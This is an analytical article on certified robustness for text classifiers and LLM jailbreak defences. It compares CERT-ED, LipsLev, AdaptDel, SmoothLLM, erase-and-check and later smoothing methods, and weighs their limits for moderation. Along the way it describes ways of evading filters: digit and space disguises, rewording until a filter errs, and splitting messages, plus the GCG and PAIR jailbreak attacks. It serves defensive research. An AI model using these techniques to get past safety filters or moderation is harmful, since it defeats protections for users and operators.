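CERT-ED's best settings gave a median radius of 2 words on AG-News and 6 on Spam-assassin, a collection of emails. Clean accuracy fell from 94.84% to 93.33% on AG-News and from 98.02% to 97.81% on Spam-assassin. It fell most on IMDB, from 93.47% to 88.26%, and the median radius there was only 2 words, although the reviews average 231 words. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the task, since a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a film review. Detecting unreliable news depends on evidence spread over the whole article, and on that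 task the median radius was 6 words and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared LipsLev with the older randomized deletion, which did much worse on AG-News. Deletion cut their network's clean accuracy from 74.80% to 48.20% and certified 4.60% of the items at one edit. On SST-2, it certified more sentences than LipsLev, 22.40% against 14.57%. But they deleted 90% of the characters, leaving scattered letters, and seem to have used networks never trained on damaged text. CERT-ED keeps whole words and retrains the classifier. Its median radius of two words on AG-News means that at least about half the items are certified against any single character edit, with a clean accuracy of 93%. LipsLev certifies 39% of the items, with a clean accuracy of 75%. Its certificates, however, are certain and don't depend on sampling.

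### The ceiling on the radius

The formula limits the radius however good the classifier is. In the best case, the top score is 1 and the runner-up score is 0, so the fraction is 1/2 and the radius can't exceed the logarithm of 1/2 to base p. That logarithm is 3.1 at p = 0.8, 6.6 at 0.9 and 13.5 at 0.95, so the maximum radii are 3, 6 and 13 words. The maximum is the largest number of words that the program deletes together in more than half of the copies.

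Raising p raises the ceiling but leaves the classifier less text to work with. The table lists the ceilings given by the formula beside the results of Huang and colleagues, with accuracy in percent and radii in words.

| Words deleted | Ceiling | AG-News: accuracy | AG-News: median radius | Spam-assassin: accuracy | Spam-assassin: median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 94.76 | 0 | 98.19 | 0 |
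| 60% | 1 | 95.07 | 1 | 98.49 | 1 |
| 70% | 1 | 94.58 | 1 | 98.23 | 1 |
| 80% | 3 | 93.33 | 2 | 97.81 | 3 |
| 90% | 6 | 91.72 | 3 | 97.81 | 6 |
| 95% | 13 | 87.75 | 3 | 97.81 | 10 |
| 99% | 68 | 25.05 | 0 | 84.19 | 25 |

The program has to delete more than half of the text to tolerate even one replaced word. At a deletion rate of 50%, a replaced word is deleted from only half the copies, which isn't a majority, and the median radius is 0 on all five of the collections tested. At deletion rates up to 90%, the median spam email has the largest radius that the method allows, so a better classifier couldn't increase it.

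This barely affects the spam filter, which labels emails averaging 228 words and is as accurate with 5% of the words as with 20%. AG-News items average 38 words, and their median radius stops growing at 3. At a deletion rate of 99%, accuracy on AG-News falls to 25.05%, about what guessing among four topics would give, because the program deletes all 38 words of an average item in about 68% of the copies (0.99^38).

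The same thing happens to short messages at ordinary deletion rates. With p = 0.9, the chance of deleting every word of a six-word message is 0.9^6, or 53%. The classifier gives every empty copy the same label, so that label wins the vote whatever the six words were. Shorter messages are even more likely to lose every word, so they get the same label too. The chance falls below half only at seven words. If the classifier labels empty text "harmless", the filter passes every message of up to six words, and if it labels empty text "harmful", the filter blocks them all.

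This happens at lengths equal to the ceilings, which are 3 words at a rate of 0.8, 6 at 0.9 and 13 at 0.95. The lengths match the ceilings because replacing every word can turn a message into any other of the same length. For example, a certificate of radius 6 on a six-word message would cover every six-word message, so it could be valid only if the classifier ignored what those messages say.

An operator could delete fewer words from short messages, but the certified radius would be smaller. Even a radius of 1 can be too large. "I will hurt you" and "I will help you" are one word apart, so no classifier can label both correctly and also have a certificate of radius 1 on either. This follows from the definition of a certificate, so it applies to every method that counts word edits. LipsLev partly avoids the problem by counting characters, since "hurt" and "help" are three character edits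 apart, but many pairs with opposite meanings are closer, such as "I will now hurt you" and "I will not hurt you", which differ by one character.

This problem is easy to miss in test collections of news and email because their texts are long. Even within AG-News, at a rate of 90%, the number of altered texts that the certificates cover implies a median radius of about 2 words for the shortest quarter of items (27 words on average) and about 4 for the longest quarter (51 words on average). Chat messages are often much shorter than 27 words.

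### A deletion rate that follows the length

The direct successor to CERT-ED adjusts the rate to the text. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the deletion rate rise with length, on the reasoning that a long text can lose a larger share of its words and remain recognisable. The rate for a text of n words is

max(p_min, 1 − k/n),

where p_min is the lowest rate allowed, and k is set so that a text of average length gets the same rate as under CERT-ED. If p_min is 0.9 and the average text has 230 words, then k is 23. A text of 460 words gets a rate of 0.95, which again leaves about 23 words and raises the ceiling from 6 words to about 13.

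A variable deletion rate complicates the proof because an attacker who inserts words changes the text's length, and with it the rate. The program therefore works out the worst-case vote for each combination of insertions, deletions and replacements that adds up to the radius. This is quick because the worst case depends only on the lengths of the original and altered texts and on how many words they share in the same order.

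Averaged over the tests, the mean certified radius was more than 50% larger than with the older smoothing methods, and clean accuracy was at most two points lower. The abstract reports an improvement of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the number of texts that a typical certificate covers. Each additional word edit multiplies that number by several million, because the attacker can choose any position and any of about 50,000 words. In the CERT-ED results for spam, going from a radius of 6 to a radius of 10 added 28 orders of magnitude. The improvement is therefore at most four or five more words, which is useful but far less than it sounds.

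AdaptDel does not help with short messages. Its deletion rate never drops below p_min, and Huang and colleagues explain in the AdaptDel paper that they set this floor because a lower rate would give short texts a radius of zero. With a floor of 0.9, all the words of a five-word message are still deleted in 59% of the copies. A variant called AdaptDel+ picks the rate for each length group by trial on the training texts. It could settle on a lower rate for short texts, which would leave the classifier more to read but shrink the radius.

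### Which models have certificates, and what they cost

The certificates against all three kinds of character or word edit cover small models. LipsLev certifies networks with a single convolutional layer that read one character at a time, while CERT-ED and AdaptDel certify RoBERTa, which has about 125 million parameters. Many guard classifiers are about that size, so the results are relevant to a kind of system that companies use, even though the largest certified model is thousands of times smaller than a leading chatbot.

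LipsLev doesn't scale easily to larger models. Both clean and certified accuracy fell with each convolutional layer that Abad Rocamora and colleagues added. They also list three obstacles to certifying transformers, the family of networks that includes RoBERTa and almost all large language models. First, the attention mechanism has no finite Lipschitz constant, so there is no G by which to divide the margin. Researchers who work on images have modified transformers to get around this, but their fixes don't carry over easily to edit distance. Second, transformers that read single characters without a tokenizer perform poorly on long texts. Third, with a tokenizer, nobody has a bound on how far one character edit can change the tokens.

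*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) indicates the size of that last problem. At a noise rate of 10%, character noise changed the token sequence by 66% to 86% of its length, while word noise changed it by 9% to 11%. The pattern held for all five tokenizers tested. This is probably partly because altering a tenth of the characters damages far more than a tenth of the words. Even so, a bound on token edits must be large to cover a few typos. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the approach, presents LipsLev as its method for edit distance on text, but LipsLev is still limited to convolutional networks.

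CERT-ED's proof uses only the votes, so it would hold for any model, but the number of runs limits its use. Each certificate takes 5,000 passes through the classifier, which took 2.4 seconds per item on AG-News and 5.8 seconds on SatNews, a collection of long satirical and genuine news articles. Huang and colleagues estimate that all the certification in their study took about 250 hours of data-centre GPU time. At 2.4 seconds each, certifying a million short messages would take one such GPU 28 days. CERT-ED was still about three times faster than RanMASK, because its copies have most of their words removed while RanMASK's keep their full length.

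An operator who wants the vote but not the proof can use far fewer copies. Huang and colleagues used 100 per text when they tested attacks, and reported that this took about a fortieth of the time of a full certification. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* tries to reduce the computation needed for the proof itself and offers "marginal guarantees". In statistics, that term usually means a guarantee that holds on average over many inputs, which is weaker than a guarantee about one particular message.

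With a larger model, the computation needed for certification would grow in proportion to the computation per run. An LLM judge that takes a second to read a message would need well over an hour of computation to certify it. The larger model would also have to give sensible labels to texts with nine in ten words missing. RoBERTa learned to do this because Huang and colleagues retrained it, which is easy for a small classifier but expensive for a large language model.

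### A stable label can be wrong

Neither calculation uses the correct label. LipsLev starts from the margin of whichever label scored highest, and CERT-ED starts from the votes for whichever label won. Certified accuracy counts only texts that the classifier labels correctly, which researchers can identify because their test texts come with the correct labels. Nobody has those labels once a classifier is in use. CERT-ED mislabels about 12% of the IMDB reviews at a deletion rate of 90%, and it would compute a radius for those reviews exactly as for the others.

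A high certified accuracy can even be a sign of a bad classifier. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues penalised G heavily while training on SST-2, one network reached a certified accuracy of 55.7%, several times what their normal method achieved. Its clean accuracy was only 56.2%, and always giving the more common label would score 55.7%. The network had learnt to give nearly every sentence the same label, which made it robust because typos could rarely change its answer. Certified accuracy therefore means little without the clean accuracy and the score of a constant answer for comparison.

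A certificate also covers edits that change a text's meaning. In the AdaptDel paper, Huang and colleagues call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for changes that preserve meaning. Six word edits can turn many harmless emails into fraudulent ones, for example by replacing an account number and a name. If the harmless email has a certificate of radius 6, the classifier is certain to label the fraudulent version "harmless" too.

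The filter computes its certificate for the text it receives, which may already be an altered version of another text. Because edit distance is the same in both directions, the certificate also covers the original if it is within the certified radius. Suppose a harmful message arrives in disguise and the filter labels it harmless with a radius of 3 words. Either the sender changed more than three words, so the certificate doesn't cover the original, or the filter would have wrongly labeled the original harmless too. An innocent message could also receive a radius of 3, so the radius alone can't distinguish these cases.

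## Whether the guarantee covers what attackers do

If a filter blocks a harmful message and has a certificate for that decision, it will also block every disguised version of the message within the certified radius. Attackers can go outside the radius, though, and researchers disagree about how useful the guarantee is given that they can. Most of the debate concerns images, and some of the arguments don't apply to text.

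### The case for proofs

Mangal, Leino and colleagues defended certified image classifiers in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023). ℓp distances measure how much an attacker has changed a picture's pixel values. A small enough change leaves the picture looking the same to people but may change a classifier's answer.

They mainly argue that a proof ends the cycle in which each defence lasts only until somebody invents a stronger attack. Recent experience with language models supports this. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported that attackers who adapted to each defence got past published defences, most of which had looked nearly unbeatable in their developers' own tests.

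Mangal and colleagues call resistance to small changes a minimum for security-critical systems, not a complete defence. A classifier that changes its answer when nothing visible has changed must be relying on something people would consider irrelevant. They compare it to one that calls a cat a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. Similarly, a spam filter that lets a message through because of one swapped letter has probably learnt a word's spelling rather than what the sender wants.

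Certificates cover distances and not meaning because nobody has a formal definition of two inputs meaning the same thing. An operator could ask a second model to compare them, but an attacker could fool both models at once, so any proof that relied on the second model would be worthless. This is a good reason to certify edit distance in text. It also means nobody can offer a proof against rewording, because nobody can say exactly which texts the proof would have to cover.

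### One message and its disguises

The argument that robustness is a minimum requirement holds only if small changes don't alter the correct answer. That is true of tiny shifts in pixel values but not always of text, where changing one letter can turn "now" into "not".

A sender who replaces six letters of "claim your free prize now" with digits might write "cla1m y0ur fr33 pr1ze n0w", which most people can still read. That counts as six character edits or five word edits, because all five words change.

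Inserting spaces is worse for a guarantee that counts word edits. Writing "money" as "m o n e y" takes only four character edits but counts as five word edits (one replacement and four insertions). Spacing out all five words of the prize message would take 16 character edits and 21 word edits, and people could still read it without much trouble.

The table compares these counts with the radii that Huang and colleagues published for CERT-ED, the method that deletes random words and takes a vote. The fifth column is for a hypothetical longer text that includes the prize message in digits as one line. The sixth adds the spaced-out "money", which brings the total to ten word edits.

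| Collection | Average length in words | Share of words deleted | Median radius in words | Covers 5 edits? | Covers 10 edits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news items) | 38 | 80% | 2 | No | No |
| Spam-assassin (emails) | 228 | 90% | 6 | Yes | No |
| Spam-assassin (emails) | 228 | 95% | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| SatNews (news articles) | 385 | 95% | 8 | Yes | No |

So a typical certificate for a long email covers one disguised line, possibly two. No useful certificate covers the five-word prize message sent alone, because a radius of five words would also include every other five-word message.

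Certified radii measured in characters are no more help. Abad Rocamora and colleagues certified only 15.83% of a set of news articles against six character edits, even though those articles are far longer than the 25-character prize message and so easier to certify.

Better proofs can't solve this problem. Suppose a theatre sends its members the message "claim your free seat now", which the filter should let through. This message differs from the prize message by one word, or five characters. If the filter blocks the prize message and passes this one, the two certified radii must add up to less than the distance between the messages, because otherwise some text between them would have to get both labels.

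If edits are counted in words, the two radii must add up to less than 1, so both are 0. If edits are counted in characters, the radii must add up to less than 5, so the prize message's radius is at most 4. The six-digit disguise is outside that radius whatever method the operator uses. A good filter will probably still block the disguised message, but no edit-distance certificate can guarantee it.

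Mangal and colleagues argue that, for images, accuracy, robustness and fast certification don't conflict in principle, provided that inputs with different correct labels are at least twice the certified distance apart. They cite evidence that standard image datasets meet this condition. Long spam and ordinary business email probably meet it too, at least when the certified distance is small. Short messages often don't, as the theatre's message shows, so the argument doesn't extend to chat.

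### Certificates for wrong answers

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. The criticism comes from within the field, as one of them, Benjamin Rubinstein, co-developed CERT-ED. They object that papers describe a certified radius as the distance to the nearest successful attack, when it is the distance to the nearest input that gets a different label. Wrong labels can have certificates too, so a certificate doesn't show whether the input is clean or has already fooled the classifier.

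A classifier can be certified as robust even if it ignores its input. At a deletion rate of 90%, the CERT-ED formula turns scores of 0.75 and 0.25 into a certified radius of 2 words. A filter that voted "harmless" three times out of four regardless of the text would therefore certify every message at that radius, which is the median Huang and colleagues report for news items.

This is compatible with a result from Mangal and colleagues that seems to contradict it. They prove that if a classifier computes a certificate for each input and declines to answer when it can't, then no input it does answer is an adversarial example. But they assume that the attacker stays within the certified distance, and they count an input as adversarial only if its label differs from the original's, so an input that gets the same wrong label as its original doesn't count.

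The operator of a moderation pipeline can't check the assumption about the number of edits, because only the altered text arrives. Often there is no original, because a spammer, unlike someone altering a photograph, can type "pr1ze" directly. The plain version is then only what a reader would reconstruct. It is reasonable to define the number of edits from that version, but the operator can't measure it.

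The two sides agree more on what an operator should do. Mangal and colleagues suggest rejecting inputs without a certificate or sending them to a person. Cullen and colleagues think the absence of a certificate is the only reliable, actionable information a certification method now provides. A moderation service could hold back every message that its filter classifies as harmless but can't certify at some minimum radius.

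Holding back every message that the filter can't certify would stop many lightly disguised messages, but also many innocent ones. If Abad Rocamora and colleagues' classifier required a radius of one character, it would hold back up to 61% of AG-News items and up to 11% of Fake-News articles. At six characters, it would hold back up to 84% of the Fake-News articles. CERT-ED with 90% of words deleted would hold back up to half of the emails at a radius of six words. These are upper limits because the published shares leave out wrongly labelled texts, some of which would also have certificates. Mangal and colleagues note that an attacker can exploit failed checks to make a system less useful. In moderation, someone could do this by flooding the human reviewers with messages that the filter can't certify.

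Mangal and colleagues consider methods based on random sampling too slow for checking inputs as they arrive, and prefer Lipschitz methods. For text, that means using LipsLev, which is faster than CERT-ED but less accurate.

Cullen and colleagues worry that certificates could help attackers. An attacker who sees that a blocked message has a radius of three words knows that three or fewer edits won't work and can start with four. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. A company with a private filter can do this easily, but it is impossible when the filter is a public model, because attackers can run the certification themselves.

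Their broadest charge is that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They accept that any improvement counts, even a partial guarantee, but they think people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other defences. They support this prediction about operators' behaviour mostly by analogy with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee for personal data that companies can use in advertising. The argument is a good reason to describe certificates carefully, but it doesn't count against an operator who understands the limits and keeps the other defences running.

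### The attacker chooses the message

Certified accuracy is an average over a collection of texts. Mangal and colleagues prove that no matter how an attacker alters the texts within the certified distance, the classifier's accuracy can't fall below its certified accuracy on the originals. The proof assumes that no permitted change alters the correct label, which is often false for short texts. It also assumes that the attacker can alter each text but can't choose which texts to send.

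That division of roles makes some sense for a self-driving car, because the signs are already on the road and a vandal can only put stickers on them. But the sender of a message writes all of it. If a filter has certificates for nine out of ten harmful requests, the attacker will look for one without a certificate.

The average can also hide which label the certificates protect. Suppose that 4% of messages are harmful, which is about the share that Roblox's filter masked in the study by Kaushik and colleagues. A filter that certified every harmless message and no harmful one would have a certified accuracy of 96% but offer no guarantee against attackers, who want harmful messages to be labeled harmless. Operators need the certified accuracy on harmful messages alone.

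Rewording evades the certificate altogether. "You have won, collect your gift today" makes much the same offer as the prize message, and every word is spelt correctly. The two are seven word edits apart, more than any certificate could usefully cover for so short a message. But a spammer can write a new sentence about as easily as put digits into the old one, and a language model can write hundreds. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may make many edits, and they list whole-sentence paraphrasing as a separate class of attack.

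An attacker who rewords a harmful message is looking for a wording that the filter misclassifies even without typos. Suppose the filter misses 2% of harmful messages, and each new wording independently has a 2% chance of being missed. After 35 wordings, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98^35, or about 51%. Real wordings of the same request aren't independent, so the true number could be much larger or smaller. But a larger certified radius doesn't change the calculation, and the successful wording may even get its own certificate for the label "harmless".

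The most serious objection to certificates in moderation is that attackers can search for the classifier's mistakes. Cullen and colleagues' point about wrong labels applies to any classifier that makes mistakes, and an operator could tolerate those mistakes if attackers came across them only by chance.

### Protection beyond the certified radius

A certificate could still be worth having if the method that produces it also makes the classifier more robust to larger changes. Huang and colleagues tested this by running five published attack programs on 1,000 texts from each collection. The programs used the classifier's confidence to choose their next change. The table gives the percentage of texts still labelled correctly by an ordinary RoBERTa classifier and by CERT-ED with 90% of words deleted. DeepWordBug changes characters in the most important words, and TextFooler replaces words with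 synonyms.

| Collection | RoBERTa: no attack | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | CERT-ED: no attack | DeepWordBug | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 94.5 | 43.5 | 22.1 | 92.0 | 56.9 | 56.1 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 94.8 | 30.0 | 8.0 | 87.9 | 49.9 | 54.0 |
| Spam-assassin | 97.6 | 80.2 | 36.2 | 97.2 | 94.3 | 95.5 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 99.5 | 78.5 | 64.6 | 99.3 | 93.3 | 93.9 |
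| SatNews | 95.5 | 61.4 | 50.7 | 93.2 | 81.8 | 83.5 |

On spam, the character attack overturned 18% of the ordinary classifier's correct answers and 3% of CERT-ED's. On AG-News, where texts are shorter, it overturned 54% of the ordinary classifier's and 38% of CERT-ED's. CERT-ED helps a great deal on long texts and modestly on short ones. Since a valid certificate rules out successful attacks within its radius, nearly all the attacks that succeeded against CERT-ED must have made more edits than the certificate covered.

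This protection comes from training on damaged text and taking a vote, and an operator can do both without computing a certificate. The certificate doesn't predict very well how a classifier will do under attack. RanMASK has no guarantee against inserted words, yet on AG-News it kept 77.3% of texts correct under Clare, an attack that can insert words, while CERT-ED kept 67.9%. Huang and colleagues think this is because CERT-ED runs faster, which let Clare make more queries in the ten minutes each attack was allowed. Clare averaged 8,891 queries to CERT-ED and 4,253 to RanMASK.

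The figures for both methods are probably too high. Huang and colleagues counted attacks that ran out of time as failures and used existing attacks not designed to beat random deletion. An adaptive attacker might, for example, spread the changes over the whole text so that few of the shortened copies escaped them.

### When a certificate would protect something

The certification papers don't measure how often real moderation services meet the conditions under which a certificate helps, so any estimate is a judgement based on how such services work.

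The guarantee covers only attackers who cannot make many edits. Such attackers are rare, because most senders write the whole message. Having to keep the text readable hardly limits edits either, since the prize message stays readable with every word altered. A limit is more plausible when the attacker controls only part of the text, such as a few fields in a standard form or a comment added to someone else's document.

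A certificate can also be much stronger if it only has to cover one kind of edit. Huang and colleagues give separate formulas for attackers who can only insert, only delete or only replace words. With a deletion rate of 90% and votes split 95 to 5, the radius is 5 words if the attacker can make any edit and 21 if the attacker can only insert. The insertion radius is larger because some of the shortened copies lose every inserted word, which makes them the same as copies of the original. With k inserted words, 0.9^k of the copies do this. If 5% of all copies voted against the winning label, at most 0.05 / 0.9^k of the original's copies could have done so, and that stays below half until k reaches 22. So a sender who pads a harmful message with up to 21 innocent words can't get a 95-to-5 vote for "harmless" if the filter would have flagged the message without the padding. This doesn't apply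 to misspellings, which count as replacements.

A certificate is useful only if the text is long and the evidence of harm runs through all of it. Emails and news articles are usually long enough, but chat messages and many requests to chatbots aren't. Length doesn't help if the harm is in one short sentence, because a few edits can add that sentence. Certificates therefore suit bulk spam and unreliable news much better than threats or harassment.

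The attacker must need particular words. A scammer, for example, may have to include a phone number, web address or brand name, which can't be freely reworded. This is common in spam but uncommon in requests to chatbots, where the same question can be phrased in many ways. When the phrase is fixed, a simpler program gives the same protection without a neural network. It flags every passage within a chosen number of edits of a listed phrase, so it is guaranteed to catch all such disguises. It also has the same limit, because a tolerance of six characters around the prize message would catch the theatre's message too.

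For the guarantee to matter, misspelling must be the easiest way through the pipeline. A small guard classifier in front of a large model may well be the weakest part, but attackers can get past it without changing any letters. The Roblox players did so by splitting messages over several lines, each of which would count as a separate text with its own certificate.

Finally, the operator must be able to delay or reject messages that lack a certificate. An email provider can move them to a spam folder, where the recipient can still find them, but a chat service that held back a large share of ordinary messages would soon lose users.

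Filtering bulk email comes closest to meeting all of these conditions. The messages are long, the sender often needs a working link or phone number, and CERT-ED barely reduces the filter's accuracy. Even there, the guarantee helps mainly against spammers who send one template with small changes. The limit on edits doesn't constrain a spammer who has a language model write a fresh email for each recipient, because those emails aren't edited copies of one text.

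## Certificates extended to language models

Supporters of certification can point out that the method has already been extended from bulk email, a narrow use, to chatbots. Since 2023, several groups have published defences that run a large language model, or the filter in front of it, on many altered copies of a prompt, and have given formulas for how often these defences succeed. Because a chatbot writes free text instead of choosing a label, these defences first reduce its answer to a yes-or-no result, such as whether it refused.

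Most certificates for language models were developed in response to one kind of attack. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from 2023, uses a model's gradients to search for a string that, when added to the end of a harmful request, makes the model comply. The string usually looks like gibberish, while the request itself is spelled normally.

### Typos as a defence

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that GCG's strings are fragile. Without a defence, the strings worked in 98% of cases on Vicuna, an open chat model, and in 51% on Llama 2. When the researchers randomly altered a tenth of a string's characters, some kinds of alteration brought the rate below 1%. Their defence exploits this fragility in four steps:

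1. Copy the prompt N times and randomly alter a share q of the characters in each copy, by inserting characters, replacing scattered ones or replacing a whole block. The program alters the whole prompt because it doesn't know where an attack string might be.
2. Have the language model answer every copy.
3. Have a second program, the judge, mark each answer as harmful or not.
4. Take the majority verdict and return a randomly chosen answer that agrees with it.

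The defence works only if the model can still read the request after the typos have broken the attack string, so a model that reads typos better would lose less accuracy. The noise is much denser than ordinary typing errors. Altering 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words (1 − 0.9^5), and altering 5% damages about 23%. With 5% altered and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA fell from 76.7% to 70.3%, and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%.

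SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate to below 1% on both models. It was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewording a request until another complies. PAIR's success rate only halved on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

Computation grows with the number of copies, but two were enough to lower GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from 52% to 3.1% with 10% of characters replaced. A tie counts as harmless, so the attack has to work on both copies.

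Robey and colleagues also describe a variant that recovers the lost accuracy by answering the original prompt whenever the vote finds no harm. They report that it protects about as well. But as they describe it, the rule would also answer the original prompt when altering the copies had defeated an attack, so the source of the protection is unclear.

### An assumption about the attack

The guarantee for SmoothLLM assumes that the attack string is k-unstable, meaning the attack fails if k or more characters of the string change and works otherwise. Under this assumption, the probability α that a single randomly perturbed copy defeats the attack equals the probability that at least k characters of the string change.

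For Llama 2, the average attacked prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the attack string. Altering 10% of the prompt changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the string. If changing five characters in the string is enough to defeat the attack (k = 5), about 99% of the altered copies defeat it, and if it takes eight (k = 8), about 78% do.

The defence succeeds if at least half of the copies defeat the attack:

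P(success) = Σ (N choose t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

With five copies and α = 0.7, the chance that the attack fails on exactly three copies is 10 × 0.343 × 0.09, or 30.9%. The chance is 36.0% for exactly four and 16.8% for all five, so a majority vote defends successfully 83.7% of the time. With α = 0.3, it succeeds only 16.3% of the time, compared with 30% for a single copy. Voting amplifies whichever result is more likely on one copy, so it helps the attacker when most copies of an attack still work.

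The SmoothLLM formula gives a weaker kind of guarantee than a certificate for a classifier. CERT-ED, which deletes random words and takes a vote, covers every text within its radius, whereas the SmoothLLM formula covers only attack strings already known to be fragile. An operator who receives a prompt can't tell whether it contains such a string or what k would be.

Read strictly, the k-instability assumption is almost never true. GCG can generate many different strings that work on the same request, and if two of them have the same length and differ in at least k characters, neither is k-unstable. This is a fault in the definition more than in the defence, because random typos would almost never turn one working string into another.

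Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found a more practical problem. They altered more and more characters in attacks on Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate fell quickly at first but then levelled off above zero. They therefore replaced the assumption with a probabilistic one, in which a share of at most ε of the copies with k or more changed characters may still succeed. This gives

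α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k altered characters fall in the string).

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organisation running Llama 2 accepts an ε of 5%. The success rate of GCG strings with k replaced characters follows the curve 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which falls below 5% at k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and SmoothLLM alters 24. At least six of the altered characters fall in the attack string in about 98% of copies, so α is at least 0.93. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest ten copies to reach a 95% chance that the defence succeeds, but by their formula two would be enough.

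The formula overestimates the protection, however, because it applies ε, an average over many attacks, to each attack individually. Suppose one attack string in twenty survives any typos and the others never do. The average is still 5%, but the defence stops only 95% of the attacks however many copies vote, whereas the formula gives more than 99.9% for ten copies.

PAIR's success rate fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off higher, so an operator has to fit a new curve for each model and each kind of attack. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested only two 7-billion-parameter models and assumed an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence. Their result can be used to predict how well SmoothLLM will stop attacks like those already collected, but it doesn't guarantee protection against new kinds of attack, and that guarantee is the main reason for wanting a certificate.

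### Erasing tokens and checking the rest

Erase-and-check provides a proof for a narrower situation. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) put a safety filter in front of the language model. The filter checks the prompt and many versions of it with up to d tokens erased. If it flags any of these as harmful, the program blocks the prompt.

If an attacker adds up to d tokens to a harmful request, one of the erased versions is exactly the original request. So if the filter flags the original request, the program also blocks the attacked one.

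The amount of computation depends on where the attacker may add tokens. If the attacker can add up to d tokens only at the end, the program checks d shortened versions. If the tokens form one block anywhere in the prompt, it has to try erasing every block of up to d tokens. If they can be scattered, it has to try erasing every combination of up to d tokens. A 30-token prompt has 466 versions with up to two tokens erased and about 768,000 with up to six. Using a filter based on DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, Kumar and colleagues needed 0.32 seconds per prompt for two scattered tokens and 28 seconds for six.

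They report a certified accuracy of 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, give 99% for DistilBERT. Each figure is the share of harmful requests that the filter flags when there is no attack. The proof extends that share to the same requests with up to d added tokens, so the figure is the same whether d is 1 or 30.

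The Llama 2 figures come from 520 requests in a single collection, AdvBench. The DistilBERT figures come from 120 of those requests, because the researchers had used the other 400 to train and validate that filter. The certificate does not cover harmful requests that the filter misses in plain form, and a filter trained on one collection may miss many requests written in a different style.

Erasing tokens can also turn harmless text into harmful text. Without its first word, "Never send money to this account" becomes the instruction it warns against. Each extra version the program checks adds another chance of a false alarm. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, 97% to 98% of harmless prompts passed when the program erased up to 20 tokens from the end. But they had generated those prompts with ChatGPT, so the result may not hold for real users.

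### Smoothing methods from 2026

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, claim certificates of useful size for a chat model, Llama-3-8B. They first train the model to recognise harmful requests from partial text. Their method then hides a random share of the user's tokens, leaves the operator's instructions intact, and takes a vote on whether the model refuses. With 70% of the tokens kept, the GCG attack's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the median certified radius was eight replaced tokens.

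The certified radius can't be right. Each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, so any given token appears in 70% of the copies. If an attacker replaces one token and the model answers wrongly whenever the replacement appears, 70% of the votes are wrong. A proof that uses only the votes can't rule out this case.

The error is in the statement of the theorem. Let ρ be the share of copies that contain none of the replaced tokens. The theorem requires the winning label's lead in the vote to exceed 1 − 2ρ, but its proof gives 2 − 2ρ. With 70% of tokens kept and one replaced, ρ is 0.3, so the lead must exceed 0.4 according to the theorem and 1.4 according to the proof. The second is impossible because the lead can't exceed 1. The table compares the published radii with the largest that the proof allows, and gives the model's accuracy (%) on the MMLU exam questions.

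| Tokens kept | Published median radius | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2 |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6 |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1 |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8 |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3 |

The corrected limits are the same as CERT-ED's at matching deletion rates.

The drop in GCG's success rate doesn't depend on the theorem and may be real. But Cheng and colleagues report the model's accuracy on harmless questions as 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another, for the same setting and apparently the same test, so it is unclear how much accuracy ordinary users would lose. Certification took about 450 hours of GPU time in total and used 100,000 copies of each prompt, compared with 5,000 for CERT-ED.

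*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) introduced a defence that, instead of adding random typos, paraphrases, summarises or otherwise rewrites each copy while trying to keep its meaning. DR-Smoothing, which Lin, Niu and colleagues present in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), combines the two approaches. It damages each copy with random character and word changes, rewrites it into fluent text, and then takes a vote.

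The guarantee for DR-Smoothing involves no edit radius. It states that the defence succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if each copy leads to a refusal with probability

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

With ten copies, a 95% chance of success requires an α of at least 0.89. Lin and colleagues call this bound tight, but the exact formula from Robey and colleagues gives 95% at an α of 0.70. In both cases an operator has to measure α on known attacks, and a new attack may have a different α.

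The experiments are more useful than the theorem. Lin and colleagues let PAIR adapt to each defence by attacking the defended model directly. The table gives PAIR's success rates in percent, with undefended models in the first row. The last column gives the percentage of harmless instructions that GPT-3.5 followed correctly.

| Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, harmless instructions |
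|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 12 | 32 | 56 | 63.2 |
| SmoothLLM | 60 | 8 | 28 | 40 | 44.0 |
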